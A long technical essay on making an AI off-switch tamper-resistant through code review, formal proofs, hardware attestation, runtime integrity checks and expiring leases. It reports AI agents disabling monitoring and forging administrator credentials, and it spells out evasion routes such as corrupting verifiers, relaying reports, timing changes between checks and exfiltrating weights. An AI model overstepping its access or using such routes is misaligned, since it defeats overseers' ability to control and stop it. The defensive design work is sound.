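Companies may not realise how few people it takes to get altered code approved. In April 2025 Meta wrote that nobody could change its build files or build process without several engineers. In its audit, Trail of Bits found that one engineer could weaken the bootloader during a routine update in the configuration it first reviewed, and that the change was "highly unlikely to ever be discovered". Meta's log would have recorded the weakened version as approved. Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days on their assessment but did not consider in depth an insider who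 could put code into the build.

OpenAI's agents have already disabled monitoring during ordinary coding jobs, and the volume of AI-written code adds to the problem. Theorem, a software verification company, argues in *lf-lean* that human review becomes the bottleneck as models write more code. A company can still choose which code gets careful human review, and the stop program should be a high priority.

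Trail of Bits recommends that each new log entry require approval from two independent teams. An engineer takes responsibility for the change, and a security representative confirms that the hash came from an automatic build of that change. This would stop one person from substituting a different program. It protects less against a harmful change that looks reasonable, because only the engineer is responsible for what the code does.

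Adding more reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers would miss a well-hidden change 30 per cent of the time. If their reviews are independent, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time. But if they rely on the same AI model to explain the change, the figure could be close to 30 per cent. At least one reviewer should read changes to oversight code without the model's explanation.

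The release key must also be kept where an agent can't reach it. A networked server isn't safe enough, since the agents in the July 2026 incident obtained the package service's signing key. The operator could keep the key in a separate device that signs only when a person presses a button. But the device will sign whatever it receives, so an agent that controls the attached computer could substitute another hash. The person should compare the hash on the device's own screen with the one the second builder obtained. Access to the log and the reference list needs equal protection, and Bakos Lang and colleagues advise restricting who can publish to the log.

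Code is easier to review when there is less of it. Apple left remote login and general-purpose logging out of its servers, and Meta removed non-essential services from its base image. Meta's image still includes the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of source code. A permission check might take a few hundred lines, few enough to review in full, but on an ordinary server it also depends on the kernel and the compiler, which are too large for a line-by-line review to be practical.

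### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification lets an operator accept code from an untrusted author. Someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so their mistakes do no harm. The operator doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the code or the proof.

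Until recently, proofs required too much expert labour to be practical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is too much for any team to read, but the proof checker can process them. The proofs also cover the compiled code, so an operator could use the hash of a proved program directly as a reference value without trusting the compiler.

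According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs built around 239 chosen entry points will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 MB. Such a proof would be useful for a monitor, because an agent couldn't crash the monitor with malformed output. But these properties are narrower than "free of bugs". A stop program that ignored every command could also pass, since it would never crash.

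For an off-switch, the specification has to describe stopping. A permission check that allows approvals to last 35 seconds, as OpenAI's Control Room does, might have to satisfy this rule:

*output*(*j*, *t*) ⇒ *approved*(*j*, *u*) for some *u* with *t* − 35 ≤ *u* ≤ *t*

The system may release output for job *j* at time *t* only if the control service approved that job within the previous 35 seconds. A program that sends stop commands is harder to specify, because whether the AI stops also depends on the network, the scheduler and the machines that receive the command.

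The specification then becomes an insider's obvious target. An agent that could edit it might exempt one category of job, and the checker would accept a valid proof of the weaker rule. Human approvers should therefore control the specification, which is far shorter than the program and its proof.

A proof also rests on assumptions about the machine. SP1 is a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. In describing proofs about SP1, the Ethereum Foundation says readers still have to trust several things, including the model of the processor's instructions, the tools that translate the code for the proof software, and the wording of the theorems. None of this covers a processor that leaks its keys or a memory module that returns old data.

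Anthropic and Theorem's proofs are for a processor that uses the RISC-V instruction set, but the Intel and AMD servers that run confidential virtual machines use x86. A stop program compiled for x86 would have a different hash, and the operator would need a separate proof for it. The approach may be practical sooner on a separate controller, because OpenTitan and Caliptra both contain RISC-V processors and their firmware is much smaller than a server's software.

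## Checking a report and the connection it came over

A verifier can compare the hash in a report with the approved one in a single line of code. Most of its work is checking whether the reported hash can be trusted, and an adversary may be able to fool a verifier that omits even one check. The table lists the checks in a convenient order, and a report has to pass all of them.

| Check | What the verifier confirms | What an adversary can do if nobody checks |
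|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The report contains the random number the verifier just sent | Reuse a report from before the tampering |
| Signature and certificates | The signature is valid and the certificates lead back to the chip maker | Write a report on any computer |
| Revocation | Nobody has reported the key or its certificate as compromised | Keep using a stolen key |
| Patch level | The chip maker's certificate shows firmware at or above the minimum level | Use an old firmware flaw to sign false measurements |
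| Debug mode | It is off | Read and change protected memory from the host |
| Measurements | They equal the reference values | Run altered code |
| Unmeasured inputs | The approved code tests everything it loads from outside | Misdirect unaltered code with altered settings |
| Connection | The report belongs to the connection it arrived on | Use a clean machine's report to cover for an altered one |

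Unmeasured inputs don't appear in the report, so a reviewer approving the code has to list every file and setting that the program takes from outside. The program should measure each one, verify its signature, or treat it as hostile.

### A report that fails one check

Suppose a server asks a key service for the key to a model's encrypted weights. The service requires firmware at patch level 7 or higher, and its verifier receives this hypothetical report.

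| Check | What the verifier finds | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 5e21 | 5e21 | Pass |
| Signature and certificates | Valid, leading to the chip maker | The same | Pass |
| Revocation | Key not on the revoked list | The same | Pass |
| Patch level | 8 in the report, 5 in the certificate | At least 7, and the same in both | **Fail** |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Pass |
| Measurement | 3f9a | 3f9a | Pass |
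| Unmeasured inputs | Approved code accepts none | None, or all tested | Pass |
| Connection | b70c | b70c | Pass |

A verifier that checked only the report would see level 8 and release the key. But the server's firmware fills in that number, and compromised firmware can fill in any number. The chip maker sets the number in the certificate, which belongs to one signing key. As on AMD's processors, firmware can't derive the signing key for a level above its own. The signature matched the level 5 certificate, so whoever signed the report had the level 5 signing key but wrote level 8 in the report.

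A half-finished update wouldn't explain the mismatch, because properly updated firmware would have signed with the level 8 key, and that signature would have failed against the old certificate.

The seven passed checks provide very little evidence here, because the same firmware supplied the nonce, the debug setting and the measurement, and could have falsified those too. The verifier should reject the whole report, and the operator should investigate the server instead of requesting another report.

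### The WhatsApp audit

Meta's Private Processing relies on checks like these to keep WhatsApp messages from Meta's own staff. In February 2025, before the launch, six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing it with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attackers are Meta insiders with physical access to the machines. A shutdown mechanism has to withstand similar attackers.

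Trail of Bits reported 28 findings and rated eight high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. All eight high-severity findings concerned what the attestation reports covered, how the software checked them, or whether outsiders could examine the approved code. None was a newly discovered flaw in AMD's or NVIDIA's hardware.

One of the eight was that a server could show the same report to any number of users, because the report contained no random number from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one virtual machine once could copy its report and the matching private key, then impersonate the service from an ordinary computer. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the report. Without such a number, an intruder who had access to a company's permission service for an hour might be able to impersonate it for months.

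WhatsApp made the same mistake as in the invented example. It enforced a minimum patch level, but it read the machine's patch level from the report and never compared it with AMD's certificate. The app now checks the certificate. According to Trail of Bits, the minimum levels are in the app's source code, so raising one presumably means sending every user a new version. An operator with a single central verifier could raise a minimum in minutes.

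Two more of the serious findings concerned data that Meta's virtual machines loaded after the hardware had measured the machines. One was a settings file that the host supplied. An engineer able to change it could make the virtual machine load a malicious program as it started, and the report would still match. Meta now allows only harmless characters in these settings and blocks settings known to be dangerous. The other was a set of tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A hostile hypervisor could use them to add a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta wrote a bootloader that verifies the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

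The repair to the tables seems more robust, because a measurement reveals any change, while whoever writes a filter has to anticipate every dangerous setting. This is another reason to measure a stop program's list of target machines.

The finding about individual processors is harder to resolve. WhatsApp accepted reports from any genuine AMD processor, even though keys from compromised ones are freely available online. AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips, so a verifier can't rely on AMD to revoke keys known to be stolen. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log, which should help auditors spot an unauthorised processor afterwards. But the app apparently doesn't refuse one, and Hess and colleagues consider the problem only partly resolved. They add that a verifier with a list of approved processors must take the chip's identity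 from the certificate, because the copy in the report is no more reliable than the patch level there.

WhatsApp required debug mode to be off, but it didn't enforce several other protective settings, such as ciphertext hiding, and didn't confirm that a machine had completed AMD's check against BadRAM. Meta replied that its kernel didn't yet support the remaining settings.

By the launch, Meta had fully resolved 16 of the 28 findings and partly resolved four. It chose to leave the other eight, all low severity or informational. Meta's engineers had missed several of the checks in the table even though attestation was their system's main selling point. An AI company that writes its own verifier should expect to miss some too, and Trail of Bits thinks other deployments are likely to repeat these flaws.

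Trail of Bits says that *negative testing*, which means checking what happens when something is wrong, could have caught many of them. Testing a verifier this way takes little work. The operator can keep a set of bad reports with one fault each, including the invented report, and confirm after every update that the verifier still rejects them all.

### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

A fresh report may still come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection, which makes a *relay attack* possible. Suppose an AI agent has altered the inference engine on server A, while server B runs the approved version. The key service connects to A and sends a nonce. A passes the nonce to B, receives a genuine report containing it, and forwards that report to the key service, which accepts it and sends A the key to the weights.

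Attested TLS is meant to prevent this. TLS (Transport Layer Security) protects most internet connections. It begins with a *handshake*, in which the two computers exchange messages to agree on shared keys. In the most discussed form of attested TLS, the server sends its attestation report during the handshake, and the report includes a value that ties it to the connection.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven candidates for that value. Four were single items: the random number in the client's opening message, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from the opening message, and the server's public key. The other three were combinations of these. The team used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In simplified form, the property they wanted was:

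*accepted*(*e*, *x*) ∧ *produced*(*e*, *y*) ⇒ *x* = *y*

Here *e* is a report. The client accepted it over a connection protected by the key *x*, and the genuine server produced it for a connection protected by the key *y*. In the example, the key service shares *x* with A, and A shares *y* with B. Attested TLS should guarantee that *x* and *y* are the same key, but all seven candidates allowed them to differ.

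The cause is that TLS computes *x* from all the messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, including the one that carries the report. The hardware therefore has to sign the report before *x* exists, so nothing in the report can depend on *x*. At best, the report can be tied to an earlier key that protects only the handshake.

What an attacker needs depends on which value the report contains. Every attack requires intercepting the connection, which is easy for an insider who administers the network, but none requires physical access. If the report contains only the client's random number, the attacker just has to pass that number along. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Software inside the virtual machine generates this key, which is separate from the attestation key in the hardware. The private key could leak through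 a bug, or someone who set up the machine might have a copy. It could also be predictable, since Sardar and colleagues note that some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poorly randomised numbers while reporting success, though they don't claim that this broke any particular product.

The attacker needs a private key from inside the genuine machine, but the protocol is still partly to blame. Requiring a fresh report for each connection was supposed to limit the damage from such a leak, yet whoever has the key can pose as the genuine machine for as long as the genuine machine keeps producing reports.

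Sardar and colleagues want developers to move urgently to attestation after the handshake. By then both computers have *x*, and the server's hardware can sign a value derived from it. In the example, B would sign a value derived from *y*, and the key service would reject it. A connection that stays open for days needs new reports anyway, so they see no good reason to keep the report in the handshake. Sardar, in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, describes the proposed replacement as still undergoing formal analysis. It is the better choice on present evidence, but it has not yet passed the kind of analysis that the older designs failed.

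Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw is in the protocol and that the hardware root of trust and remote attestation itself are intact, contrary to some headlines that declared confidential computing broken. This is correct about the research, which assumes the hardware is sound and doesn't test it. But an operator loses the key to the weights whether the flaw is in the protocol or the hardware.

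Van Lare, an executive at the confidential computing company Anjuna, recommends attesting each machine first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret. An impostor without the secret couldn't connect. The weak point is delivering the secret, which must reach only the attested machine. If the sender encrypts it with a public key from the report, a leak of the matching private key could again let an impostor connect. Anjuna says its products already work this way, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

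The affected projects have responded unevenly. The developers of Cocos AI, the system named in CVE-2026-33697, acknowledged the problem in December 2025 and published it in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In August they disclosed that on AMD machines Cocos AI could also accept reports in which the field for the nonce and the connection was empty, so a report could skip both checks. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable code in July, and a draft internet standard was withdrawn a day later. Privasys moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September.

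That month Sardar and colleagues still counted two implementations, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI, as vulnerable. Edgeless had published an advisory about relay attacks in July. In Meta's system, adding the phone's random number stopped attackers from reusing old reports, as Trail of Bits intended, but it doesn't stop them from relaying new ones. Meta's updated specification combines a nonce with the server's public key, which is another of the seven candidates. Trail of Bits' audit didn't find the relay attacks, but the firm now recommends attesting a value derived from the record of the handshake.

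### Who runs the verifier

WhatsApp's verifier is the app on each user's phone. It contains AMD's root keys and Cloudflare's public key, and it closes the connection if a check fails. The app checks only one of Meta's virtual machines, the Orchestrator, which then checks the ones that run the AI models. The phone can rely on the Orchestrator's checks because it has already verified the Orchestrator's code. However, it is easy to leave a component unchecked in a chain like this. One of the audit's high-severity findings was that the virtual machines running the models didn't verify the attestation of their own GPUs. If an operator's monitor is a language model, someone has to be responsible for checking the GPU it runs on.

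Whoever needs to be convinced that the shutdown path is intact should own the verifier. A regulator needs a separate verifier that receives the reports directly and uses the regulator's own nonces, because otherwise it has only the company's word that a report passed. An AI company checking its own agents can run the verifier itself, but on separate machines managed by administrators who don't also run the research cluster.

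The monitored agent must not be able to reach the verifier, because corrupting it may take only one edit, whereas forging a report requires a hardware flaw or a stolen key. In the invented example, deleting the comparison with the certificate would turn the failure into a pass. An agent could also lower the minimum patch level or change the result before it reaches the key service.

"Reach" has to include indirect routes. An agent can reach the verifier by writing or reviewing its code, deploying its updates, or logging in with forged credentials. The agents in the July 2026 incident forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's systems, and could have used them to get into any verifier that accepted them. The verifier also depends on data it fetches from outside, such as the list of revoked keys. If it keeps using an old list whenever the download fails, an agent can keep a stolen key in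 use by blocking the download.

Running two verifiers written by different teams is a reasonable precaution for something as valuable as the key to a model's weights. An omission like WhatsApp's would then matter only if both teams had made it. Checking a report takes milliseconds, so most of the extra work is in writing and maintaining the second program.

### How strong the signatures are

Attestation assumes that nobody can work out a private key from its public key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to challenge assumptions of this kind. They weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

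On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a more serious problem in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms from the US standards agency NIST. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, and critical systems sooner. They are not publishing their methods.

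Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up the same move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a joint statement by US agencies that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, because the advisory still allows a larger curve, P-384, and an older method, RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA. That is a reasonable objection to an inference based on wording alone. But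 Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that Google's Chrome will stop trusting P-256, the standard 256-bit curve, for certificates used to verify other certificates, while still trusting 2048-bit RSA there. P-256 is usually estimated to be the stronger of the two, so Chrome's decision supports Valsorda's reading better than anything in the advisory does. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive advising people to assume that all RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

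If Valsorda is right, Intel's SGX and TDX reports, which have used P-256 signatures, are more exposed than AMD's SEV-SNP reports, which have used P-384. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA.

Someone who could compute a private key from a public one could forge reports without visiting the machine or exploiting its firmware. Breaking one processor's key would let them sign false reports for that processor. Breaking a key that the maker uses to sign certificates would let them invent any number of processors that appear genuine, and a firmware update wouldn't fix this. A list of approved processors limits this damage if it records each processor's public key, because the attacker then has to break a key on the list.

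Only a small group of people knows what such an attack costs. Garrett guesses that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong one on a disk. Physical attacks on TEEs cost even less. But an AI agent can run a computation more easily than it can get someone to open a server.

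Anthropic and OpenAI have a particular reason to worry, because the weaknesses emerged during tests of their own unreleased models. Agents running on such models may also one day try to defeat the companies' shutdown mechanisms. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their internal models, but a model that can help find a weakness once may be able to find it again without that access.

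An operator can start by moving the connections that carry secrets to post-quantum key exchange, which is already widely available and which Valsorda recommends for these connections first. Without it, an adversary could record the transfer of a model's decryption key today and decrypt the recording later with a quantum computer. In 2025, Hess and colleagues noted that WhatsApp's connections lacked post-quantum key exchange. They rated this as informational, which now looks too low, on the grounds that no quantum computer could exploit it.

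Attestation keys are harder to change because the maker builds them into the chip. After the timing leak in August, the Trusted Computing Group advised moving away from RSA, but the December advisory is a reason to move away from P-256 too. For machines with older TPMs, RSA with the firmware fix and a strict time limit on answers is probably the least bad option.

New hardware should support ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard that Valsorda recommends. Makers have a strong incentive to offer it because, from January, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. However, Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic, published the same week, slightly weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, though without any practical break. A chip that signed each report with both P-384 and ML-DSA would protect an operator if either one failed, provided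 the verifier required both signatures.

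## Keeping the evidence current while the system runs

A report can pass every check and be out of date a second later, because the start-up measurement does not change when someone alters the running stop program in memory. An intruder could also alter the program after one report and restore it before the next.

Security researchers call this gap the *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, studied it on very small processors, such as those in sensors. They warn that malware may not need to know the schedule, because it can erase itself when a request for a report arrives. Their remedy is a hardware component that records when the program memory last changed and includes that time in the report. This works because the processors they studied run code from only one region of memory, so the hardware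 only has to detect changes there. A small controller that cuts a server's power might be able to use the same method. Servers themselves need a different method because they constantly load new code into ordinary memory.

Re-signing a server's start-up measurements shows only that the server still responds and has its key. To learn anything about the running system, the operator needs software or hardware that measures it again.

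### Files as they load

Linux's built-in *Integrity Measurement Architecture* (IMA) does part of this job. When software opens a program or another file on a chosen list, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register with it. IMA can also stop software from opening a file that has the wrong hash. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, regularly collects the log and the signed register values from each server and compares them with the operator's reference values.

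IMA is good at catching files that an intruder alters and then restores. The register can't return to an earlier value until the machine restarts, so if the altered version of a measured file ran once, its hash stays on record. Detection can also be quick. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which researchers ran an unapproved script on a server. Keylime detected it in under a second, and the other servers had cut their connections to that machine after about three seconds.

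However, IMA hashes files, not running programs. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which proposes using attestation to catch cheating in video games, lists Keylime as not inspecting running memory. An intruder who changed the stop program only in memory would therefore leave no trace in the log. Keylime's *Attestation Security* also warns that the log doesn't guarantee a file's current state.

The log has other gaps. IMA normally records an unchanged file only the first time it is used after a restart. If an old, flawed version of the stop program has already run, running it again may add no new entry, so the operator should restart the server after replacing that version. For some scripts, IMA records only the interpreter, though newer versions of Linux are starting to fix this. The log also omits files that the operator's policy doesn't cover. The sample policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*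 skips several file systems, and a policy that covers only programs would miss a change to the stop program's settings.

Checks can also raise false alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises experiments in which Ruffin and colleagues found that unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail Keylime's checks. They also found five weaknesses that could let an attacker avoid detection. Generating the reference values automatically as updates arrive helps with these problems, but whoever controls that process can approve altered files.

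### Checking the kernel

IMA is part of the Linux kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel can switch it off or change its rules. *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that the many proposed extensions to IMA have the same weakness. The kernel therefore needs checking too, and because it runs as long as the machine does, the check has to examine the kernel's memory.

*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that keeps its evidence current while it runs. It uses LKIM (Linux Kernel Integrity Measurement), a tool that looks for the kinds of change an intruder would need to make to keep control of a kernel, such as redirecting its internal functions. The system checks the kernel before any programs, because a corrupted kernel could falsify the evidence about everything above it. When the researchers loaded a malicious module into the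 kernel, the next check detected it.

The team also showed that a corrupted kernel can disable IMA, which would let an intruder replace LKIM with a dummy that always reports success. Another weakness is that LKIM gets its information from the kernel it is checking. Thomas and colleagues deal with this by assuming an adversary who doesn't tailor the attack to their tools and can't corrupt the kernel quickly enough to time the attack around the scheduled checks.

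Those assumptions may be reasonable for ordinary malware, but they are risky for an AI agent with administrator rights. The agent may be able to read the checker's source code and observe its schedule, and it can act in seconds. Thomas and colleagues propose running LKIM where it can read the kernel's memory directly and the kernel can't alter LKIM, for example using the privilege levels inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. LKIM would then no longer depend on the kernel's answers, but they haven't built this version. An agent that could time its changes precisely would still be a problem.

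For ordinary programs, they recommend avoiding the need for memory checks. Their test system, which filters messages between two networks, starts a new process for each message, so a malicious message can't leave behind a corrupted process that mishandles the next one. A stop program could likewise start afresh from its measured file for each stop command. This seems to be one of the easiest protections to add, although the kernel and any stored records still carry over between commands.

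### Following a program's path

An attacker can sometimes misuse a program without changing its code, by making it run its own instructions in an order its programmers never intended. The hash of the code would still match. *Control-flow attestation* can detect this by reporting the path the program took. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version for the small computers built into machines.

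Suppose a permission check has four steps. Step 1 receives a request, step 2 looks up the job, step 3 releases the output and step 4 refuses it. The toy hash from the TPM example can turn each path into one number, using the steps in place of the measurements. Only two paths are legitimate, so the verifier accepts only their numbers, 513 and 409.

| What happened | Path | Hash | Verifier's decision |
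|---|---|---|---|
| The job has permission | 1, 2, 3 | 513 | Accept |
| The operator has revoked the job | 1, 2, 4 | 409 | Accept |
| An intruder makes the program skip the lookup | 1, 3 | 169 | **Reject** |
| An intruder changes the job's record from "revoked" to "approved" | 1, 2, 3 | 513 | Accept |

In the last row, the data is wrong, so correct code follows a legitimate path and releases output it should have refused. More frequent reports wouldn't help, because each would contain an acceptable hash.

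Real programs also have far more paths. Twenty yes-or-no choices in a row allow about a million, and loops add more. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), most recent designs therefore send the verifier a full log of the path instead of a single hash. The paper adds that earlier designs relied on the possibly compromised device to send the evidence. Some newer designs interrupt the program to send the log, for instance when storage is full or a time limit expires.

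The slowdown depends heavily on the method and the program. *LightFAt* (2024) reports that hashing every step can make complex programs run hundreds or thousands of times slower. It proposes watching the processor's performance counters for unusual patterns instead, which adds much less overhead but gives only indirect evidence of the path the program took. Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues (2017) moved the recording into hardware in *LO-FAT*, and their prototype on a RISC-V processor never had to pause. This approach could suit a small separate controller.

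For larger programs, *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes a way to record each change in control flow in protected memory. Each recording takes about as long as an ordinary function call. The slowdown was greatest for programs that branch constantly, such as the Python interpreter and the chess program Stockfish, and small for numerical work. Much AI software uses Python, so recording a whole inference engine could slow it considerably. It makes more sense to record only the permission check, which is short and has few paths.

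Each machine's report also covers only its own path. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes a compromised controller that sends a smart lock a command to open. The lock executes the command correctly, so its own attestation shows nothing wrong. Similarly, if an intruder prevents the monitor from sending a stop command, the stop program's reports will be clean because the program is running correctly.

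### MITRE's framework

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has published a plan for combining several of these methods. The plan, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), divides the evidence into three layers.

| Layer | Question | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine, up-to-date TEE? | The hardware's signed report, firmware versions, debug mode |
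| Image | Is the approved software installed? | Hashes of programs and settings, signatures |
| Runtime | Is the running system still behaving as expected? | Kernel checks, newly loaded files, new processes, network connections |

A failure in any layer counts as a failure for the whole machine. The runtime layer also has a third result, "alert", which lets operators record unusual behaviour without acting on it while they learn what is normal. If an operator leaves a stop program in this mode indefinitely, unusual behaviour in that program will only produce a warning that someone has to read.

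The framework adds controls for AI systems. Hashing a model's weights at start-up could take too long, since they can exceed 100 GB, so the machine verifies them as it decrypts them. It also hashes the files that define the guardrails, including system prompts and filter rules, and checks whether the inference program's network connections and system calls match an expected pattern. These controls would be useful if the monitor is a language model. But the machine checks the weights and guardrails as they load, and the framework includes no way to hash them again in memory. The framework relies on outside tools to detect changes in a model's outputs and hasn't yet defined how to report those changes.

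Spina and colleagues also acknowledge that their basic kernel checks, which compare a few important tables and the list of loaded modules, don't detect changes made through the kernel's own debugging and tracing features. Systems that don't look for those changes have to disclose the gap. The framework's scope also excludes denial of service by the host and attacks that alter only data.

The framework also places the software that evaluates the evidence inside the TEE or next to it, and sends only a signed verdict outside. This protects private data and avoids exporting gigabytes of kernel memory. But a regulator then has to trust a verdict from the company's own machine. The framework recommends including a hash of the software's rules in the evidence, which would at least show which rules the company applied.

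The current version is a draft for public review, dated May 2026, and lists an open-source implementation as future work. It shares three authors with Thomas and colleagues, and one contributing company, Invary, makes software for checking running kernels, so it isn't independent support for kernel checks. For now, it is mainly useful as a list of what an operator should measure and disclose.

### How long a change can last

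The framework recommends collecting runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default. Suppose a verifier takes 2 seconds to check each report, and permission to run can last up to 35 seconds after the operator withdraws it, as in OpenAI's Control Room. In the worst case, an adversary makes a detectable change just after one report:

1. At 0 seconds, the adversary alters the code.
2. At 60 seconds, the server sends its next report.
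3. At 62 seconds, the verifier rejects the report and withdraws permission.
4. At 97 seconds, the last cached permission expires.

If *I* is the interval between reports, *v* the time to verify one and *p* the time for permission to lapse, the longest a detectable change can persist is:

*T* = *I* + *v* + *p* = 60 + 2 + 35 = 97 seconds

Thomas and colleagues' full check took an average of 5.48 seconds, including 5.05 seconds for the kernel. An adversary could alter something just after the check had measured it, so the time the check takes would raise the limit to about 103 seconds.

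The adversary might also block the report instead of letting it fail. The framework recommends treating a machine as failed once it has sent no report for twice the reporting interval. With a 60-second interval, the machine would be treated as failed at 120 seconds, and permission could last until 155 seconds. An operator could act on the first missing report instead, but then a brief network fault would count as a failure.

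The next table shows the effect of reporting more often. The last column gives the slowdown that Thomas and colleagues measured when their test machine compiled the Linux kernel, a demanding task.

| Interval | Longest a detectable change can last | Longest if the server goes silent | Reports a day from each server | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 97 seconds | 155 seconds | 1,440 | 0.3% |
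| 30 seconds | 67 seconds | 95 seconds | 2,880 | 1.4% |
| 15 seconds | 52 seconds | 65 seconds | 5,760 | 2.3% |
| 5 seconds | 42 seconds | 45 seconds | 17,280 | Not possible, because the check takes longer than the interval |

Shortening the interval from 60 seconds to 15 looks worthwhile. Copying 100 GB of model weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 80 seconds, so an agent that had disabled the stop program could finish within the 97-second delay that a 60-second interval allows, but not within the 52 seconds that a 15-second interval allows. Going below 15 seconds gains much less, because verification and cached permissions account for 37 seconds of the delay. Shortening the life of a permission would then help more.

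The measured slowdowns come from a four-core desktop computer with a simulated TPM, and a large AI server could behave differently. More reports also mean more false alarms. If one report in a million failed because of a random fault, 10,000 servers would produce about 14 false alarms a day with a 60-second interval and 58 with a 15-second one. False alarms would be rare on the few machines that run the permission service.

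Shorter intervals also make it harder to hide a temporary change. If a change to memory lasts 10 seconds, a check every 60 seconds has about a one in six chance of catching it, and a check every 15 seconds has about a two in three chance. These odds apply only if the adversary can't influence the timing or tell when a check is coming. For this reason, *ERASMUS* (2017), a scheme in which devices measure themselves on a schedule, relies on a clock that software can't alter.

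None of these figures applies to a change that nobody measures. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) adds that shortening the time between measurement and decision helps only if the measuring component can be trusted. If an intruder changes a job's unmeasured record from "revoked" to "approved", the formula for *T* does not apply, because no report will ever fail. If the record exists only in memory, the change might last until the next restart, which could be 24 hours away even with nightly restarts. If the service saves the record to disk, the change could survive the restart. The operator can reduce this risk by having a separate machine sign every permission, so that the check rejects any record edited without the signing key.

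## Making the system stop when the evidence fails

Rejecting an attestation report doesn't by itself stop the system, and an adversary who controls the server or the network can block a stop command. The operator can make the system stop by default by giving it a *lease*, a permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. If an adversary blocks the renewal messages, the lease expires and the system stops.

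A component that the adversary cannot alter must still enforce the expiry. Designers have tried putting this component in several places, from a key service to the circuits of an AI chip.

| Design | What it does | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation-gated key release | Keeps an unapproved machine from decrypting a model's weights | Confidential virtual machines |
| Permission checked by software | Stops a model's output when permission lapses | OpenAI's research infrastructure |
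| Authenticated watchdog timer | Resets a machine unless an outside party keeps extending the time | Three small boards for connected devices |
| Active root of trust | Guarantees that trusted code runs when a chosen event occurs | A very simple processor |
| Embedded off-switch | Stops parts of an AI chip from computing without a licence | Nowhere yet |

### Keys and leases

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a commercial key service for companies that license their models to customers. The service checks both the inference program and the options the customer started it with. Checking the options matters for a shutdown path because an insider might otherwise start the approved program with its permission check switched off.

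The hardware's report covers the virtual machine at launch, but several programs may start inside it later. They would all present the same report, so one program could collect a key meant for another. Confidential AI therefore had to give each program a separate identity.

Withholding the decryption key prevents a model from starting, but once the inference program has decrypted the weights, withholding the key has no effect until the program restarts. The program therefore also needs a lease to limit how long it runs.

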